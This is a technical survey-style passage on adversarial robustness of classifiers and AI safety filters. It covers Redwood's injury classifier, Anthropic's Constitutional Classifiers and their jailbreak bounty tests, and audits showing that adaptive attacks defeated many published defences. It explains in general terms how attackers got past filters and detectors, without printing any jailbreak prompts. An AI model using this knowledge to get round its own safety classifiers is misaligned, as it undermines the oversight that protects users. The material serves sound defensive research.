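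The table compares the first and last classifiers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Clean injuries missed | False alarm rate | Minutes per success, without the tool | Minutes per success, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After three rounds | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

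Adversarial training doubled the attack size needed to fool the classifier while false alarms fell slightly, so a lower effective threshold can't explain the gain. Sentences that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that training removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

However, the tool nearly cancelled the benefit of the defence. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to beat the hardened classifier, only slightly longer than contractors without it had taken to beat the original. The attackers' skill also mattered. The contractors' successes against the hardened classifier were often borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hinted at a death, but members of the research team found more blatant failures using other strategies.

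Redwood Research wrote in a retrospective that its original goal was a system that never produced a sentence describing an injury, as far as Redwood could tell. Its filter fell far short of that goal, because a contractor could beat it in half an hour.

### Two misses against three

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not hurt performance on ordinary stories. They labelled 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Three of the four classifiers each missed two of these, and the fourth missed three.

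With so few misses, large differences in the true miss rate can go undetected. Two misses in 2,447 give a recall of 99.92%, but the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.01% to 0.30%. If adversarial training had doubled the true miss rate, raising the expected number of misses from two to four, the hardened classifier would still have had about a 24% chance of missing two or fewer. If training had halved the rate, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 26%.

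If each classifier had its own test set of the same size, each set would need about 22,000 injuries to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% level. That is nine times as many as in the experiment. To find that many at their natural frequency, people would have to label about 900,000 continuations per set. Ziegler and colleagues used the same set for both classifiers, which makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but they also noted that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

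The experiment does show that adversarial training didn't cause a loss of recall as large as the ten or more points lost in the image and malware experiments. The false alarm rates are much more precise, each accurate to about 0.3 points, because they come from almost 98,000 harmless continuations.

### Why a quarter of false alarms did no harm

A false alarm rate of 25% would make most filters unusable, but it did little harm in this experiment because the generator could write another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one, up to 100 times. The classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's proposed sentences, so an accepted sentence took an average of two to two and a half attempts.

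Ziegler and colleagues used this freedom to set very low thresholds. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, with a 50% preference for the filtered ones meaning equal quality. They then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that people preferred the filtered continuations at least 48% of the time. The classifiers rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. With the hardened classifier, an estimated 2 in 100,000 accepted sentences contained an injury, compared with about 2,400 in 100,000 without a filter.

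An email provider can't ask the sender for a different message, so it would have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall and a smaller attack size. The classifiers' ROC curves on ordinary stories stayed close together at higher thresholds, so adversarial training probably wouldn't have reduced clean recall much there either. The final timed attacks used only the low thresholds, though, so the doubling of attack size might not hold at a false alarm rate an email provider could accept.

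### Spam detection in Gmail

Google (2023) reported that replacing the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers raised the spam detection rate on live traffic by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. The change also reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%.

The replacement is called RETVec. Older methods look up words or parts of words in a fixed dictionary, so an unusual spelling can turn a familiar word into an unknown one (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *RETVec*). RETVec instead writes each of a word's first 16 characters as a 24-digit binary code, and a small network converts the codes into 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained the network on words from 157 languages, together with altered copies, so that different spellings of a word get similar numbers. The spam classifier then receives almost the same input whether or not someone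 has misspelt the word.

Removing spelling variations resembles the rounding step in the theoretical examples, which undid an attack before the classifier added up its evidence. The defence doesn't have to give up useful features, because these variations carry little information about whether a message is spam.

The public benchmarks in the paper support this explanation. RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy on clean text across four datasets and three kinds of network, compared with 87.1% for the best alternative. Classifiers that used it were up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words had typos, and over 10% less susceptible to attacks on individual characters. Most of the gain on clean text came from multilingual data. On the two English datasets, an older method was slightly more accurate.

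The Gmail figures are harder to interpret. Detection rose while false alarms fell, so the scoring function must have improved if Google compared both versions on the same mail. But Google doesn't give the rates themselves. If 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier detected at most 72% of the spam in the comparison, since 1.38 times its recall can't exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the maximum is 62%. The figure may therefore describe one component of a larger system, or only spam that is hard to catch. DMARC Report, an email security site, also gives an unconfirmed figure of a 17.71% fall in missed spam. Combined with a 38% relative increase in detection, that would imply that recall rose from about 32% to 44%.

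Live spam includes both plain and disguised messages, so detection on live traffic is an average of clean and robust recall, weighted by the share of each kind of message at the time. Operators care about this average, but it can fall as spammers adapt. Google's announcement gives no attack size, such as the effort a spammer needed to get past the new filter.

### Filters for a chat model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chat models, has published attack tests and refusal rates for its filters. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The greatest concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful questions in a field, such as the production of chemical or biological weapons. It would let someone without expertise get help with every step of a long process.

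In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check questions to the chat model and another to check its answers. The second gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop an answer midway. To train the classifiers, they wrote a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted subjects, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then translated, paraphrased and otherwise altered these examples.

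The results come from three versions of the system.

| Version | Restricted subjects | Test of robustness | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | human attackers, at least 3,000 hours | about 44% |
| Improved version | the same | prompts recorded from attacks on the prototype | about 1.7% |
| Chemistry version | chemical weapons | automated jailbreaks | 0.38 points more than without the filter |

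About 183 people actively attacked the prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten set questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's.

But a filter that refuses 44% of traffic can't go into service. The chemistry version had a much lower refusal rate and allowed 4.4% of automated jailbreaks to succeed, compared with 86% for the chat model alone, but no human attackers targeted it. The strongest evidence of robustness and the lowest refusal rate therefore come from different systems. The medical network with two sets of layers had a similar problem, since one set provided the accuracy and the other the robustness.

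The increase of 0.38 percentage points also comes from only 5,000 conversations, so it represents 19 extra refusals. Anthropic described it as not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the filter has no effect, because a filter can only add to the refusals the model already makes.

The average also hides large differences between users, so a chemist could find the filter intrusive while most users never notice it. In WildChat, a public collection of chats, the filter blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations, about nine times the increase on general traffic. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry test and 26% of those in a much harder test.

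Sharma and colleagues found ways to reduce this conflict. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same robustness. Adding training examples of permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%. Examples of harmless chemistry lower the scores a filter gives normal inputs, so the operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without causing more false alarms. Both findings are consistent with the view of the theorists who attribute much of the trade-off to limited data and models that are too small.

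### Three changes in the successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that uses less compute and is meant to be more robust and refuse requests less often. They made three main changes.

First, a single "exchange classifier" now judges the answer together with the question. Some answers look harmless alone but not next to the question that prompted them. In principle, seeing the question can't make the best possible test worse, because the test could always ignore it. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

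The second change reduced the cost by using two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

In the first two-stage version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about a tenth of the traffic on to it. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the large classifier on everything. With newer models and better engineering as well, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

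Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But the second stage can't catch what the first one misses, so if the first sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, the whole system can't catch more than 98%. An attacker who learns to fool the first stage also avoids the second, as with the shortcut in the multi-stage malware detectors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of harmful exchanges from their internal attack tests.

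The last change combined classifiers that make different mistakes. The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model computes anyway while writing its answer. For one publicly available model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of live traffic to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second classifier's and compares the sum with a threshold.

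The example with normally distributed scores shows why it helps to combine classifiers that make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each have a clean recall of 75% at 1% false alarms, and an attack lowers both scores equally. The table shows what happens when the operator averages their scores and keeps false alarms at 1%.

| Correlation between the two classifiers' errors | Clean recall | Median attack size |
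|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 75% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.99 |
| 0 (independent errors) | 97% | 1.36 |

Averaging cancels some of the noise in the scores of normal inputs, so the operator can lower the threshold without adding false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, separate classifiers and combinations of them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose data they had not used in training. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The separate classifiers' scores agreed more with one another than with the probe's, and combining the probe with the larger separate classifier let through the fewest attacks. They chose the combination weights using the same exchanges, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well. The attackers had targeted other systems, so this test doesn't show how the combination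 holds up against someone trying to defeat it.

### Counting failures against human attackers

Human attackers targeted the new systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The rates below are per 100,000 queries, and the costs are relative to the earlier design.

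| System | Failures | Queries | Failure rate | Refusals on live traffic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the chat model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 chemistry version.

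The failure rates are much less certain. The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate, but this rests on 13 failures against 2. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, which received that share of the queries. The chance of two or fewer is then

P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) · 0.245ᵏ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, for k = 0, 1, 2

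A difference at least this large in the expected direction would therefore occur by chance a quarter of the time. For the final system, with one failure against 13, the probability is about 0.15.

Together, the three new systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045, which is modest evidence that the new designs as a group are harder to break. The evidence may be weaker than this, because the calculation assumes that queries are independent. A few skilled people, each sending thousands of related queries, can determine the result.

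The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier, which would make the new systems look weaker than they are. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

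Even the number of queries depends partly on the filter. The count includes only queries from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a threshold meant to leave out participants who were using the free access for something else. A filter that refuses more can therefore increase the number of queries counted, which lowers its failure rate.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the reward programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. By the 3/T rule, this rules out only a mean time to find such an attack of less than about 580 hours, for attackers of the same skill. The earlier design failed this way four times in 695,000 queries. At that rate, there would have been about a one in three chance of seeing no such failures in the 198,000 queries sent to the final system.

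Participants in the two-stage system's reward programme found no attack that got it to answer all the questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. As in the Redwood experiment, the results from paid participants understated what more capable attackers could do.

### What the refusal rates compare

Cunningham and colleagues describe refusals as falling from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is how much the chemistry version increased refusals in a test on 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system would have refused during a month on live traffic in December 2025, when it ran in the background without blocking anything. The two systems also cover different subjects.

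The paper's own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of live queries. Compared with that version, the final system cut refusals by about a third, rather than by seven eighths. The final system needs much less compute than the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, but it refuses more queries than either, so the figures don't show an improvement on every measure at each step. The measurements come from different periods and models, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic.

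Filters whose thresholds give equal false alarm rates on one collection of normal inputs may not have equal rates on another. The earlier design and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations at their chosen thresholds, but on live traffic the earlier design refused almost twice as many queries as the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also had fewer failures per query, so it did better on both measures.

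A refusal rate is not quite a false alarm rate, because it includes correct refusals. If a share π of queries is harmful, then

refusal rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · false alarm rate

A filter can thus lower its refusal rate by missing more harmful requests. That could explain the whole fall from 0.073% to 0.050% only if the filter had stopped catching harmful requests that made up at least one in about 4,300 queries. Such a large loss seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires measuring recall.

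Cunningham and colleagues don't report recall on plain harmful requests, and neither do Sharma and colleagues in their main results. The tests with human attackers provide some indirect evidence. Anyone could have asked the set questions without disguise, and if that had worked, the attackers would have collected the rewards within minutes. So the filter and the chat model's own training together must stop the plain versions of those questions.

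However, each test had only eight to ten questions, and some were much easier to get answered than others. In the 2025 programme, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. Recall could vary just as widely on the many harmful requests outside the set. To measure it, researchers would need to run the filter, at its deployed threshold, on a few thousand plain requests covering all the restricted subjects, but they would not need human attackers.

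## Audits of metrics and of published defences

Some common measures of robustness improve when a classifier catches less, so readers need to know its recall on undisguised harmful inputs to tell whether it has become harder to evade or has only stopped catching the inputs that were easiest to disguise. Other measures look good because the attack in the test was weak, or because the tester left out some of the false alarms. When researchers rechecked published defences, they often found that little of the reported gain remained.

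### Averages that leave out the misses

Suppose a malware detector catches ten files. An attacker can disguise five of them by adding 1 kilobyte each and the other five by adding 9 kilobytes each, so the mean attack size is 5 kilobytes. A new version of the detector misses the first five files and treats the others as before. The mean attack size over the files it still detects is now 9 kilobytes, an apparent gain of 80%. If each missed file counts as zero, the mean is 4.5 kilobytes, a loss of 10%.

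The attack success rate has the same flaw. With a budget of 2 kilobytes, it falls from 50% to zero between the two versions, although both have a robust recall of 50%.

In general, the average over detected inputs is the true mean attack size divided by clean recall:

E[d(X) | d(X) > 0] = E[d(X)]/R(0)

The average attack size over detected files rises whenever a defence loses a larger share of its recall than of its mean attack size over all files. Multiplying the published average by clean recall at the same threshold corrects this, so an average of 9 at a recall of 0.5 becomes 4.5, but many papers don't report that recall. Attacking only the malware that every defence detects ensures that the averages cover the same files, though it favours files that are easy to detect. Certified recall for patches avoids the error by counting every object.

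### Randomized smoothing and its certificates

An average can mislead even when it counts every miss as zero. The clearest case is randomized smoothing, a popular way to obtain certificates for large networks. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy. An attacker who changes the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the probability of the answer falls most if the base classifier gives it everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability after the change is

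Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The answer stays the same as long as this exceeds one half, so no L2 change smaller than the certified radius can alter it:

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, an input with p = 0.9 has a radius of 0.64, and one with p = 0.99 has a radius of 1.16. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noisy pictures has a clean accuracy of 81% after smoothing with σ = 0.25, 69% with σ = 0.5 and 52% with σ = 1.

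Researchers often rank smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that predicts the same class for every input can have an arbitrarily large average. Noise never changes its prediction, so the probability p of that class under noise is 1, and the true radius is infinite on every input that belongs to the class.

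In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so the tester runs the base classifier on N noisy copies and calculates a lower limit for p that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If all the copies agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/N), which approaches 1 as N grows. Sun and colleagues compared the constant classifier with a useful one on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The useful classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. After smoothing, its clean accuracy is therefore 100%, compared with 50% for the constant classifier.

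| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher, because the useful one cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. At the 100,000 copies that researchers normally use, the constant classifier's average is about 1.9.

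A constant classifier used as a guard flags either everything or nothing, so fixing the false alarm rate would expose it immediately. Easy inputs would still dominate the average radius, however. If p is the share of an input's noisy copies that are classified correctly, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an already safe input adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds the same amount, while raising it from 0 to just under one half adds nothing.

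### Training for a better average

Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius did worse on hard pictures. To test whether neglecting hard pictures was enough to raise the average, they designed a training method that drops the hardest ones partway through, shows the network the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on the easiest ones. The method achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with plain training on noisy pictures and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by average radius, all at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with at least the stated radius. The last column, calculated from the published curves, gives the average radius with each picture's contribution capped at 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

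| Training | Average radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.5 | Average radius capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.287 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 0.283 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% | 0.273 |

The cap reverses the ranking because the average radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against attack size, and most of the newer methods' advantage lies at radii well above 0.5. Someone who expects attacks that large may still prefer the newer methods. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object to a single number that hides the loss at small ones. Seven of the 13 conference papers they reviewed claimed the best results so far based on the average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every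 radius.

Their own experiments also show that neglecting hard pictures isn't always harmful. When they dropped the hardest pictures without making the other two changes, clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 stayed at about 81% and certified accuracy rose at every radius they reported up to 0.75. At σ = 1, the same step lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. Some of the dropped pictures may have been too noisy for the network to learn anything useful from them.

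Sun and colleagues recommend instead reporting the best certified accuracy across all noise levels at each radius. If the number of noisy copies varies between tests, they recommend publishing the distribution of p, measured with about 100,000 copies per input. One model is then better than another if, for every value from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs have a p at least that high.

If testers published this distribution separately for harmful and normal inputs to a guard, readers could work out recall, false alarms and attack size from it. Let p be the probability that the base classifier flags a noisy copy of an input, and let the guard flag the input when p exceeds t. Clean recall is the share of harmful inputs with p above t, and the false alarm rate is the same share for normal inputs. By the same argument as before, the certified radius of a flagged harmful input is σ(Φ⁻¹(p)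 − Φ⁻¹(t)). Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.28σ to the radius of every harmful input that the guard already flags, but also causes more false alarms.

### Attacks that were too weak

Certificates can't overstate a classifier's robustness on an individual input, but most defences don't provide them, so their reported robustness depends on the attack used to test them. PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even when the classifier has many adversarial examples.

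*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine uncertified defences from one leading conference, all of which were said to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Some used image processing that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

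Athalye and colleagues found a way around each problem. If a defence first cleaned up the picture, they ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could search without passing through all the steps. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on useless gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

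They also listed five signs of a weak attack:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs don't cover every way a gradient can mislead. Athalye and colleagues had noted the same limitation when they published the list.

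### Thirteen defences tested again

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. Its attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The table gives some of its results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

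| Defence | Measure | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds Are Odd (detects attacks by adding noise) | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | Robust accuracy | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors beside an ordinary classifier | Robust accuracy at 5% false alarms | 30% | 11% |
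| Adversarially trained detectors that also classify | Robust accuracy at 5% false alarms | 55% | 37% |

The first defence adds noise to a picture and checks how much the network's scores change. This test detects standard attacks. PGD makes the network far more confident in the wrong class than it is in the right class on ordinary pictures, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes the picture back across it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, which left little difference to detect. The defence detected 17% of attacks made with the simpler version of this method. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, it detected none, so it flagged attacked pictures less often than clean ones.

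Some of the defences lowered accuracy under attack. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone on the same kind of network. ME-Net's training had used an attack too weak to find the worst changes, so the network had not learned to resist them. Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, added little to the 42.5% accuracy that its underlying network kept on its own.

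Tramèr and colleagues had expected the adversarially trained detectors to withstand attack. The defence has one detector per class, and an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. The original attack wasted part of its budget by targeting whichever wrong class had the highest detector score, even if the classifier had predicted another. The new attack targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result.

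In all but one case, the designers of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. ME-Net's network, for example, kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without its reconstruction step or adversarial training, while an ordinary network would keep almost none. A defender can reply that few real attackers have full access to the model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers of varying strength who lack that access. Such a test can justify a narrower claim, but all thirteen defences in the re-evaluation had claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge.

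Adaptive attacks still overturn good results, as they did in 2025 with the Android malware detector PAD-SMA and with a processing step that had seemed to improve the 2024 record on CIFAR-10.

### From a detector of attacks to a robust classifier

Several of the defeated defences tried only to detect attacked inputs and refuse to answer, rather than classify them correctly. Designers have often overestimated how well this works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that ten early detectors failed, and that many of them missed even attacks that were not designed to evade them.

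Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is easier only by a factor of two in attack size, if computing time doesn't matter. Take a system that can either label an input or reject it. Tramèr counts it as robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

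1. Run the system on the input z that arrives. If the system accepts z, return its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z, the search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The system correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, so the answer is right. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

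Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. This detector rejects an input if the classifier outputs a different label for some point within ε/2 of it. It therefore rejects clean inputs within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem offers a quick check on published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any that researchers have managed to build, then either its designers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their attack was too weak. Most papers don't report robust accuracy as Tramèr defines it, so he calculates a cautious estimate:

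robust error ≤ false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + clean error

Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% clean error that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false alarm rate of up to 20%. These three rates sum to 44%, which leaves robust accuracy of at least 56%. That implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. On handwritten digits, they claimed that the same detector resisted changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often have swapped one digit for another.

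Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 failed because they implied a classifier more robust than the best one then known. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Passing the check does not prove that a detector is robust. The Odds Are Odd was one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66% at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier, but Tramèr and colleagues had cut its detection rate to zero a year earlier.

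The main objection is that step 2 requires a search that takes too much computation for anyone to carry out on a large network, so a working detector could exist even if no practical classifier were equally robust. Tramèr agrees that robust classification takes far more computation than ordinary classification on some artificial problems, and his theorem doesn't rule out fast detectors for them.

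He doubts that this rescues the detectors for photographs. People recognise slightly altered photographs quickly, and CIFAR-10 networks can classify all their training pictures correctly under attack, so a lack of data seems to limit them more than a lack of computation. The slow classifier needs no more data than the detector it comes from. In a later scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that more computation does help, but they used it to train larger networks on many more synthetic pictures. The slow classifier uses its extra computation only when it classifies a picture, and no one has shown that this can make up for missing data.

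Certified defences allow another comparison, because a weak attack can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These results closely fit the factor of two, although Tramèr considers them weaker evidence because unlimited computation would certainly help to produce certificates.

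Tramèr points out that proofs of a trade-off for classifiers also apply to detectors. In the model with one strong feature and many weak ones, the detector doesn't even gain the factor of two, because if it rejects the attacked inputs, it must also reject the clean inputs that look exactly like them. The limit of δp/(1 − p) therefore holds for detectors at the same budget, with rejected clean inputs counted among the errors δ.

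A guard that flags an input when it detects either harm or tampering is a single classifier. The limits on robust recall at a given false alarm rate therefore apply to it directly, as long as the tester counts the false alarms from both kinds of detection.

### RADAR and its false alarms

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) claims to have removed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Its method, RADAR, leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and adversarially trains a second network to detect attacks. The training attacks are adaptive, meaning they are designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

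Lapid and colleagues report that before this training, adaptive attacks of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 got past both networks between 37% and 99% of the time, depending on the architecture. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time, and the rate was zero for four of the six architectures. The detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean pictures. Lapid and colleagues also report that clean accuracy did not change. It stayed at 92.4% for the smallest network, for instance. They reason that it can't change because the classifier is the same as before.

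Those accuracy figures leave out the clean pictures that the detector rejects. With 5% false alarms, the accuracy of the whole system could be as low as 87.4%. If the attack results hold, the detector stops nearly all attacks, which would otherwise almost always succeed. By the break-even rule, an operator would then gain from RADAR once attackers alter more than about 5% of the inputs. Although this would still be a trade-off, it would be an excellent one compared with those of most defences.

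Tramèr's check casts doubt on the attack results themselves. For the weakest CIFAR-10 system, subtracting false alarms (5%), successful attacks (6%) and clean errors (7.6%) from 100% leaves 81% robust accuracy. The strongest system has 89%. These results are for a budget of 16/255, so they imply classifiers with equally high robust accuracy at 8/255. The record network of 2024 reaches only 73.7%, despite its vast synthetic training set. Lapid and colleagues trained their detectors on just part of the standard CIFAR-10 training set.

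The attacks in these tests also generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, which is one of the five signs of a weak attack. An attacker with a larger budget can still make a small change, so the true success rate can't fall as the budget grows, even though larger changes are easier to detect. With smaller budgets, success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reached 17%. If the 17% was measured on the weakest CIFAR-10 system, that system's implied robust accuracy drops to about 70%, which is no longer above the record.

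Lapid and colleagues used two attacks that other researchers had designed to defeat detectors, which is more than most of the 14 earlier papers did. They also observed that the attacker's loss soon stopped improving after RADAR training and took this as evidence of robustness, but a useless gradient would produce the same pattern. Their step size of 0.03 was about half the largest budget, so the attack may have been too coarse to find changes that fool both networks. The closest precedent is a pair of systems from 2020 with adversarially trained detectors, which also looked strong until Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective.

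The detector's 5% false alarm rate would add to the guard's own. A fair test would therefore allow an undefended guard the same total rate. In the example with normally distributed scores, lowering the threshold of a guard with no detector until its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 6% increases clean recall from 75% to 93% and the median attack size from 0.67 to 1.45.
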